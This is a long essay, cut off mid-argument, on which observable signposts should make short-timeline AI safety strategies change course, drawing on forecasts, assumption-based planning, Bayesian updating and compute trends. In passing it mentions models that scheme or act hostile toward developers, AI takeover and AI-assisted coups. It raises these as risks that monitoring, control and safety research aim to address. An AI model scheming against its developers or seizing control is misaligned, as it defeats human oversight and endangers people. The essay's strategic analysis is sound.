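# Which observable signposts should make short-timeline AI safety strategies change course

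## What a short-timeline strategy assumes, and what a signpost is

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, use these forecasts to decide which projects can finish in time to matter. Several organisations in the field plan on the assumption that AI able to transform the world will arrive within about five years. A short-timeline strategy is a plan whose value depends on that assumption. Because the assumption could be wrong, people following such a strategy need to know what they would expect to see if it were. Planners call such an observation a signpost.

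A timeline is best stated as a probability distribution over years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known proponents of short timelines. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Acting on the median alone would mean preparing for the next term and ignoring the other 65% of the probability. The essay's author has a median of 2038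 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred, so the two forecasts overlap a good deal even though most people would call one "short" and the other "long".

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it meant something like ten to twenty years. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, describes the old debate as between people who thought an enormously consequential technology might be a couple of decades away and people who thought preparing for it was a waste of time. Toner points to a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Many people now known for long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, roughly what people with short timelines used to expect.

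Short timelines used to mean a deadline fifteen years off, which made it sensible to start slow projects early, such as founding a research field or training students. With a deadline three years off, those projects would produce results too late, so a belief in short timelines is now a reason against them.

### Which event the forecast is about

A probability distribution over years means little until someone defines the event it forecasts. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the median for full automation of human labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research institute RAND with text largely drafted by language models, cites this 69-year gap. It distinguishes between when a capability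 first exists, when it is widely used, and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forethought uses looser tests, and AI needs to meet only one of them: it could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The essay picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI crosses it, as the upheaval is likely to disrupt whatever comes to fruition afterwards.

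The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, also tracks milestones inside AI companies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This compares two hypothetical losses, so the engineers may well keep their jobs after the milestone has passed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition for its calculations, in which the AI, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive as today's human coders would be without any AI.

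A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. It must meet the standard for an Automated Coder and have what the project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the model, its taste must match what a company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best.

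Neither milestone amounts to transformative AI, which could arrive much later. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative AI, so these numbers somewhat overstate the wait for transformative AI. Still, a forecaster who predicted the exact date of the Automated Coder could be wrong about transformative AI by years.

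### What people do when they bet on short timelines

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a plan of this kind in January 2025. Hobbhahn assumed that by 2027 AI might replace a top researcher at a leading AI company, and that the company would accept a delay of no more than three months for safety. The plan also assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

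The plan aims to reach the point where AI does much of the safety research itself, using a system that is not secretly working against its developers and that nobody can steal. Its top priorities are therefore measures a company could take by extending existing methods: keeping the models' written reasoning readable and monitoring it, limiting the damage a model could do even if it were hostile, testing for scheming, and tightening security. Fundamental research into how neural networks work is a lower priority because waiting for its results is too risky on this schedule.

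Much of that list would be worth doing on any timeline, but the order of priority depends on the date. Someone who expected to have fifteen years would probably rank the fundamental research higher and would have less reason to take current techniques as given.

The AI Futures Project's advice depends more openly on the date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If so, they write, it is extremely urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This plan is unusually easy to check because they state the condition it depends on.

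A team can prioritise quick results without assuming short timelines. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of AI models moved from a long-term attempt to understand them fully towards work likely to help safety at once or within six to eighteen months. Lindsey's reasons are that models already misbehave in ways that need investigating, and that reading their outputs may become a less dependable way to catch misbehaviour. Both reasons would still hold if timelines were long, so a signpost pointing to long timelines would not be a reason to reverse the change.

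Betting on short timelines crowds out work that takes years to have an effect. Forethought's examples include founding a field or an organisation, building a movement, doctoral study, foundational research and writing a book. The author estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The essay favours hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants. The author worries that people who already work on the AI transition have gone past hedging and into betting. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, chiefly because their effort does more good if those timelines turn out to be true. On that view, somebody with a median forecast of 2038 could still follow a short-timeline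 strategy, so evidence that shifts the forecast need not change the plan.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a method for finding the weak points of a plan while working for the US Army around 1990. The Army's long-range planners had relied on extrapolating trends, which works badly when the future is as open as it became after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from a plan that already exists and ask what has to be true for it to work. The method has five steps:

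1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, meaning those that some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Define signposts for them.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to protect an assumption or, if its failure would be welcome, to bring the failure about.
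5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure of an assumption.

Dewar's later solo book of the same title (2002) renames the important assumptions "load-bearing" and explains the steps using a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain and a "no" from the person invited are both signposts. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow their car is a hedging action.

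The second step deliberately requires only that an assumption's failure be plausible. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues note planners would not have picked as the most likely cause. They advise against dropping assumptions from the list early merely because their failure seems improbable.

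In 1993 Dewar and colleagues defined a signpost as an event or threshold that "clearly indicates" a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Dewar later added that a signpost, once detected, calls for action by managers or planners. By the later definition, a number that people watch but would never act on is not a signpost.

Dewar and colleagues take "clearly" in the earlier definition to mean that the indication must be both unambiguous and genuine, and they acknowledge that it seldom is. In one future that the Army studied, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this was happening, nor would interventions in three of the next four conflicts, or even in all of the next seven. Each would count as a corroborating instance, and someone would have to judge when there were enough. Dewar and colleagues also prefer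 signposts that are hard to fake. That standard is hard to meet for AI, because much of the most relevant evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in how people interpret it.

Their most successful example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, as described in a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract gas from the Troll field, and the case for it assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. European countries helped keep prices up by informally agreeing to leave no more than 35% of their oil and gas markets open to the Soviet Union. A political thaw could end the agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore asked who might lead a thaw, and listed potential leaders and reform-minded economists, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985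 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

This event was close to an ideal signpost because it was specific, hard to fake and early. Eight years later, Dewar and colleagues still described the end of the 35% limit as about to happen. They concede that Schwartz gives no details of what Shell did in response. The case is therefore rather weak evidence that naming a signpost in advance improves decisions, but it is good evidence that planners can name one and then see it appear.

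Sometimes no warning comes in time. The authors mention the anti-tank weapons that surprised Israel in the 1973 war, and conclude that where such a surprise is possible, an organisation should begin hedging without waiting for a signpost.

### The load-bearing assumptions of a short-timeline bet

The short timeline in Hobbhahn's plan depends on five assumptions: that computing power keeps growing, that AI agents keep handling longer tasks, that skill on tests carries over to real work, that funding continues, and that AI speeds up AI research. The plan also makes assumptions that have little to do with dates, such as that no company will be willing to stop racing.

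A revised forecast gives a rough measure of how much some of these assumptions matter. During 2025 the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model, and on a like-for-like comparison the median date for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding relative of the Automated Coder, moved five years later. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up AI research less before it takes over all coding. Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff added about one year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another. The remaining year came from revised parameters, mainly for how fast the length of tasks AI can manage grows. Many of the model's inputs are guesses, and by November 2026 progress had been faster than it predicted, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. The breakdown still shows that modest changes in these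 assumptions move the date by years.

The assumption about computing power mainly concerns training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, but it also covers the compute researchers use for experiments. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project saw a significant chance that growth in such inputs would slow in the near future as developers ran into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. Most of those limits depend on money. Companies buy chips and power years before they earn the revenue that would justify them, so continued purchases depend on investors' willingness to wait.

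The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, typically 50% or 80%. Forecasters extrapolate this trend to a length that seems to imply full automation of coding. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It also concedes that tests are only a proxy for ability in the real world, where tasks are messier and success is harder to check. If the proxy is poor, time horizons could keep rising without AI getting closer to fully automating coding.

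The belief that transformative AI will follow soon after AI becomes a good programmer rests on the assumption that AI speeds up AI research. In some of the project's simulations, a Superhuman AI Researcher leads to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out and further progress has to wait for more compute.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set explicit triggers for reassessment. Their examples include AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are triggers for people who plan on long timelines, whereas people who plan on short ones need triggers based on evidence against short timelines.

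| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Milestone it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | Sustained slowing in the growth of training compute | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Agents keep handling longer tasks | A longer doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double) for the time horizon | Automated Coder |
| Skill on tests carries over to real work | High test scores without matching economic effects | Transformative AI |
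| Money keeps flowing | A fall in AI investment or in the growth of AI revenue | Transformative AI, by way of computing power |
| AI speeds up AI research | AI progress that stays at its old pace while engineers get much faster | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The rows are not independent. Investment pays for computing power, so a funding crash would trip one signpost and later another, and a planner who treated them as separate evidence would count one event twice. A change in one row can also offset a failure in another. For example, if AI made research much more efficient, slower growth in computing power would matter less.

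Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost, since the evidence may lie outside their own organisation, as much of it does for AI safety groups. Outsiders can estimate computing power and investment fairly well, but the speed-up of AI research happens inside a few companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI and on how a company allocates its computing power. These figures would help, but a safety organisation using them would be relying on data from the companies it is monitoring.

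The table has its last column because a reading can inform a plan only once someone has linked it to a milestone, and that link can be less certain than the reading itself. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That brought the milestone closer without any agent completing a longer task. By August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because the level that would mark the milestone is less uncertain. Kokotajlo puts that level at about twenty.

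Which signposts should change a plan also depends on the milestone the plan prepares for. An Automated Coder could be running inside one company while national productivity figures look ordinary. Flat figures would therefore be a serious warning to an organisation preparing for mass unemployment by 2030, but they should matter little to someone following Hobbhahn's plan, which is about the months when AI takes over research inside the companies. That person should worry much more if engineers kept getting faster but the research did not.

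## When a changed forecast should change a plan

A planner who has bet on short timelines and then sees a signpost has to estimate both how much the observation lowers the probability of short timelines and how low that probability must fall before another plan does better. A small drop can be enough to justify switching if the current plan was only just worth following, but even a large drop can leave the current plan the best option. Some people overlook this threshold and treat any evidence against short timelines as a reason to change course, while others carry on because short timelines still look more likely than not.

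### How far an observation moves the forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds:

odds of long against short timelines afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if timelines are long, divided by its probability if they are short. Suppose a planner gives 60% to short timelines and 40% to long ones, so the odds of long to short are 2 to 3. The planner then sees a signpost that had a 30% chance of appearing if timelines are long and a 10% chance if they are short. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 6 to 3 and the probability of short timelines drops from 60% to 33%.

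An alarming event can still be weak evidence about timelines. Suppose a sharp fall in the share prices of AI companies has a 30% chance of happening if timelines are long and a 25% chance if they are short, since investors panic in both cases. The ratio is then 1.2, so the planner's probability of short timelines should fall only from 60% to 56%. The absence of a signpost is also evidence. The signpost with the 30% and 10% chances has a 70% chance of not appearing if timelines are long and a 90% chance if they are short, so if the period passes without it, the planner's probability of short timelines should rise from 60% to 66%.

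Nobody can look these ratios up. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no resolved cases to calibrate against, because general human-level AI is a one-time event that has not yet happened. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and forecasts of economic impact as weak ones. But they say explicitly that these ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. A planner could know the growth of computing power to the nearest percent and still have little idea how much more likely a slowdown is if timelines are long than if they are short. The better course is to try several ratios. For the planner who starts at 60%, a ratio of 2 gives 43% and a ratio of 5 gives 23%. If the same plan is best at both ends of that range, the exact ratio does not matter.

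When signposts are causally linked, multiplying their separate likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. Suppose AI investment falls and, a year later, growth in computing power slows, and that each event on its own would be three times likelier under long timelines than under short ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, which cuts the probability of short timelines from 60% to 14%. But investment pays for computing power, so once investment has fallen, a slowdown is likely whatever the timeline. If the slowdown then has a 90% chance under long timelines and a 75% chance under short ones, it contributes a ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is 3.6, and the probability of short timelines falls to 29%, about twice the first estimate. Forecasters should therefore judge each later signpost by how much likelier it is under long timelines than under short ones, given what has already happened.

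Relying on other people's forecasts can also lead to counting the same evidence twice. If someone revises a forecast because the length of tasks AI agents can handle has stopped growing, and revises it again when well-known forecasters lengthen their timelines, they have probably done this, because the forecasters were looking at the same tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors.

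### How far the forecast must fall

Let *p* be the probability that timelines are short. Let *G* be what the short-timeline plan gains over the best alternative if they are short, and *H* what it loses to that alternative if they are long. On average the short-timeline plan is ahead by *pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is positive, and the plan is worth keeping, as long as

*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*)

If *G* is 4 and *H* is 2, in whatever unit the planner uses for good done, the break-even probability is 2/6, or one third. The planner whose forecast fell from 60% to 33% is now at the break-even point. At 50% or 40%, the original plan was still better, even though short timelines were no longer the more likely outcome.

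Changing plans also brings losses, because staff need retraining, half-finished projects lose their value and partners lose patience. If these losses come to 0.5 on either timeline, the change is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*H* − *pG* is greater than 0.5, or when *p* is below 1.5/6, which is one quarter. The signpost with a ratio of 3 is no longer enough, and this planner would need evidence with a ratio above 4.5. A rival organisation already following the long-timeline plan, with the same losses from changing, should switch to the short-timeline plan only if *p* rises above 2.5/6, or about 42%. Between 25% and 42%, the two organisations can agree on the forecast and both be right to keep their different plans.

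That gap gives some protection against noise in AI forecasts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, and finding that the mood had swung back by the time it came out. An organisation that followed both swings would have changed its plan twice and ended up where it started. A planner who expects more swings of this kind should require the forecast to fall somewhat further than the switching cost alone requires.

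*G* and *H* are guesses too, which weakens the formula. With *H* at 2, halving *G* raises the break-even from one third to one half, and doubling it lowers the break-even to one fifth. So an argument about what a plan is worth can matter as much as a signpost.

### One plan, several break-even points

Organisations usually run many activities rather than choosing between two complete plans. Some activities have their effect within months and others take a decade, so the relevant probability for each is the chance that transformative AI arrives before that activity has had its effect.

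In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues for slow work on the grounds that AI forecasts should be wide. He thinks a narrow forecast would leave almost no chance that other well-informed people, who still disagree, are closer to the truth. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. His examples of slow work include founding fields, writing books, training promising students, making a major career change, and rising through a government or large organisation. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best option about half the time after accounting for timelines.

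In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord still gave a median of 2038 but allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value. Ord argues that even this is a small discount on a project that would do ten or a hundred times as much good as the quick alternative.

Ord also gives two examples of slow work that succeeded. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risk, because he feared advanced AI was too close, but he later met many people who said the book had led them into the field. These examples show how much slow work can achieve, but they are poor evidence about the risk of starting it now, because transformative AI did not arrive in the meantime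 and any slow project from that period had the time it needed.

An invented example shows how the break-even points differ. A policy brief takes a few months and is worth 1. A PhD takes five years and is worth 2 if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and a new research field takes ten years and is worth 5 on the same condition. If a slow activity is worth *M* when it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, it beats the brief as long as the chance that AI arrives first is below 1 − 1/*M*. The planner starts with a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years and 75% within ten, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if AI is more than five years away as if it is closer.

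| Activity | Wait | Value if in time | Break-even chance that AI arrives first | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief | A few months | 1 | None (it is the yardstick) | Very small | Very small |
| PhD | 5 years | 2 | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| New research field | 10 years | 5 | 80% | 75% | 58% |

The evidence makes the PhD worth starting now, while the new field was worth starting all along, even though it is much slower. So the activities to reconsider after a signpost are those close to their break-even points, which are not necessarily the slowest. The values also depend on the person. Few people can found a field, and for everyone else the brief may still be the best option.

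### Whether effort counts for more when timelines are short

The example assumes that a policy brief does the same amount of good on any timeline. Many people in AI safety would disagree, because they think leverage, the good an effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true, is higher on short timelines. Suppose the brief is worth 3 if AI arrives within five years and 1 otherwise. Before the evidence, the brief has the highest expected value, at 2.2, compared with 1.25 for the new field and 0.8 for the PhD. Afterwards, the new field has the highest, at 2.08, compared with 1.67 for the brief and 1.33 for the PhD. The same evidence now justifies starting the new field, while the PhD remains a poor choice, which is the opposite of what the table suggested.

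In a reply to Forethought's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for focusing on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them counts for more. The world will also closely resemble the present one, with the same companies and methods, which makes it easier to plan for. Short timelines are also more dangerous, and Greenblatt thinks most kinds of safety work achieve more where the danger is greater. Greenblatt also forecasts much shorter timelines than Ord does, with about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

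In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Levin, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, shows how much can depend on leverage. He compares taking an entry-level policy job with doing a master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, and make no difference after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equal seven ordinary years. Levin then replaces the single date with Greenblatt's rough estimate of how the importance of decisions about AI is spread over time: 15% before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The degree is now the better choice, because the student loses the first 15% but gains 18% (40% of the next 45%).

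Finally, Levin adds leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The years before 2029 now make up 44% of the total, and the years from 2029 to 2036 make up 43%. By taking the degree, the student would give up 44 points to gain about 17.

Levin admits that the multiplier of three may be totally wrong, since it comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would still favor the job over the degree in this example, so somebody who accepts even a weak form of Greenblatt's reasoning should probably take the job.

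Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether the advantage exists. The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time would let the safety community grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, at 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six. More time would also improve people's understanding of the problem, since researchers have analysed some of the dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years. But MacAskill and Taylor accept that governments and other funders would also have longer to act, leaving fewer good opportunities for everyone else.

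Their less familiar argument concerns the value of preventing a catastrophe. The benefit of lowering the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people then get to have. If AI arrives very soon and improves very fast, a small group is more likely to seize power, which makes that future worse. If AI arrives much later, authoritarian governments, above all China's, are more likely to control it. Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that the future is most valuable if automation comes in 2035. Compared with automation in 2027, Taylor estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 29% more, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. The earlier date is therefore the better target only if someone could cut the risk in the 2027 world by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for each point they could cut it in the 2035 world.

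These figures are rough. The two authors' estimates of how likely a near-best future is to begin with differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the date, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines ahead. Their structural point still holds, because anyone who compares timelines only by how much risk they could remove leaves out one of the two factors that need to be multiplied.

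The practical disagreement is also narrower than the title of their note suggests. It is mostly about funding and about work on how good the future will be if AI does not take over. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once probably clear the bar and should concentrate on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. For people working on how good the future will be, they tentatively suggest timelines as long as 2045, since that work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. Greenblatt calls this last argument the most sympathetic objection to the short-timeline view, but he doubts both of its premises: that much of the field's effort should go to such work, and that the work has more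 leverage on long timelines.

A person's view of the overall danger also matters, and it can favor planning for either short or long timelines. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually short timelines, so those who want to prevent it should prepare for them. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive mostly in cases where AI takes longer, and effort could achieve more in those cases.

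### Changing back, and the cost of being early

Delaney gives another reason to start with a short-timeline plan: it is easier to switch from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one than the reverse. A team that prepared for AI in three years and learns that it has fifteen has time to draw up a new plan, but a team that began a fifteen-year programme and learns that it has three cannot recover the years it has already used. In the formula, the smaller loss from switching favours the short-timeline plan when the two look about equal. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if timelines turn out to be long, more so than work aimed at long timelines does if they turn out to be short.

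The argument doesn't hold for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community or negotiating some kinds of international agreement. Suppose a research field needs eight years to become useful and transformative AI is twelve years away. A field founded today would provide four years of useful work. If its founders waited five years for clearer evidence, it would provide none, and extra money could not make up for the delay. For such work, waiting to start until a signpost appears amounts to betting on short timelines.

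Sarma and colleagues consider a broader, common argument that governments should plan for early AI because preparing too late is worse than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation seems to have cost only some money for testing, monitoring and skilled staff, all of which a government could use anyway.

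They weigh this against downsides that are real but hard to measure. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Poorly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and hamper defensive uses of AI, and nobody can list the research that such rules discouraged. They also note that the asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution, because each further measure seems minor compared with a possible catastrophe.

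These hidden costs belong in *H*. A planner will tend to set *H* too low, because the costs are spread out and slow to appear, and so keep a short-timeline plan for too long. Ord describes a habit that has the same effect. People avoid slow projects, even when the expected benefit is greater, because they dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete. Ord says that feeling foolish afterwards does not show that the decision was wrong. Both tendencies suggest that the right time to change plans is somewhat earlier than a planner first estimates.

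### Plans that timeline news should rarely touch

In *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that most decisions do not need this kind of calculation. Brundage thought the right actions are mostly the same within a reasonable range of timelines, though a one-year timeline and a hundred-year timeline would call for different ones. These actions include improving risk assessment for AI systems, coordination between developers, placing capable people in companies and governments, serious regulation, and basic safety research. After about a decade of work in AI policy, Brundage could recall few cases in which a more confident forecast would have helped much.

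Such a plan has an *H* close to zero. If *G* is 4 and *H* is 0.1, the break-even probability is about 2%, and a planner who starts at 60% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 60 to reach it. No signpost in this field is likely to be that strong, so organisations whose work resembles the items on Brundage's list can reasonably ignore most news about timelines.

Readers of the essay raised exceptions. If a measure helps only when powerful AI comes within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending twice as much on the measure, which matters a great deal for projects that could use up a funder's whole budget. A technology that takes thirty years to have an effect loses more than half its value to somebody whose median for powerful AI is twenty years away. Brundage agreed that paying for computing power or backing a particular AI company could depend on timelines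 more than ordinary policy work does.

The objection is also somewhat weaker now than in 2022, when Brundage could treat a one-year timeline as an extreme. Ord's much longer forecast still puts 10% of its probability within three years and another 10% beyond a hundred. The extremes at which Brundage agrees that actions should differ are therefore now inside or near the range that a single cautious forecaster takes seriously.

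For governments, Sarma and colleagues separate investments that hold up on any timeline from policies that depend on one. The investments that hold up include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if they are long. They also match each kind of policy to its own evidence:

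- Security measures should respond to what AI systems demonstrably can do, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research and skills should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- Help for displaced workers can follow measured changes in jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the benefit and retraining systems that would deliver it.

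The advice on workers shows why some preparation has to start before the evidence arrives. A government can wait until it sees job losses to start paying workers, but if it also waits to build the payment system, the payments will come too late.

### Which activities change first

When the probability of short timelines falls, planners should first drop the activities that do harm if timelines are long. Ord warns against making statements that will discredit the field if AI takes longer than expected, and against compromising on values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies and governments. Spending down financial reserves is another such activity. An activity with a *G* of 4 and an *H* of 4 breaks even at a probability of 50%, so the planner whose estimate fell from 60% to 33% should stop it at once, even while keeping the rest of the plan.

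New commitments come next because they don't require switching away from existing work. At 30%, the same planner should keep the existing team on course, because the figure is above one quarter, but aim the next grant or hire at longer timelines, because it is below one third. This lets an organisation respond to moderate evidence with little disruption, and it is easy to reverse.

On Forethought's reasoning, funders have a weaker case than safety researchers for concentrating on the next few years, so a modest signpost should change a grantmaker's budget before it changes how a researcher spends the week. People doing direct work inside AI companies and in important government posts should change course last, because they have the most to contribute if AI arrives soon. Even Ord, who wants more slow work, thinks people who are in a position to achieve something now should continue.

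Ord thinks the field needs somebody preparing for each plausible date, but that each person can specialise in the one that suits their skills and opportunities instead of hedging. A shift in the forecast then calls for a few people to switch, starting with those for whom the choice was already close. In a group of twenty, three might take up slower projects while the other seventeen carry on as before.

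## A slowdown in the growth of computing power

Slower growth in computing power would hold back AI progress in two ways. Training runs would be smaller than they would otherwise be, and a smaller run usually produces a worse model if the methods are the same. Companies would also have computing power for fewer experiments, so they would find fewer ways to get more out of later training runs.

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In October, Epoch AI noticed hints of a further slowdown in chip sales, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull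 before Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began to record sales of its new Rubin chips.

The leading companies show no slowdown so far. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The figure for training compute is less reliable because outsiders have little data on closed models since early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Growth in training compute could have slowed months ago without anyone outside the companies knowing.

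### How training compute has outrun the supply of chips

Training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while companies keep changing how they use those chips, for example by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Companies should reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

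The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Two companies that started with 20% and kept growing that much faster than the world total would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow little faster than the industry. To keep growing fourfold, they would need the industry's capital spending to more than double every year from a level near $1 trillion. According to the essay, progress would probably not stop at that point, because even flat spending adds chips every year and companies can still find better methods.

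A company can also move chips from experiments to training. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two after growth in the company's total compute had slowed. During that time, training compute would not reflect the slowdown, even as the experiments needed for later models fell behind. Total research compute is therefore a better signpost than training compute alone.

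### From slower compute growth to later milestones

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete. They started from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that companies spend on research also grew at a roughly constant rate. Their argument has five steps:

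1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a number for the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms that are twice as good have the same effect as twice the compute.
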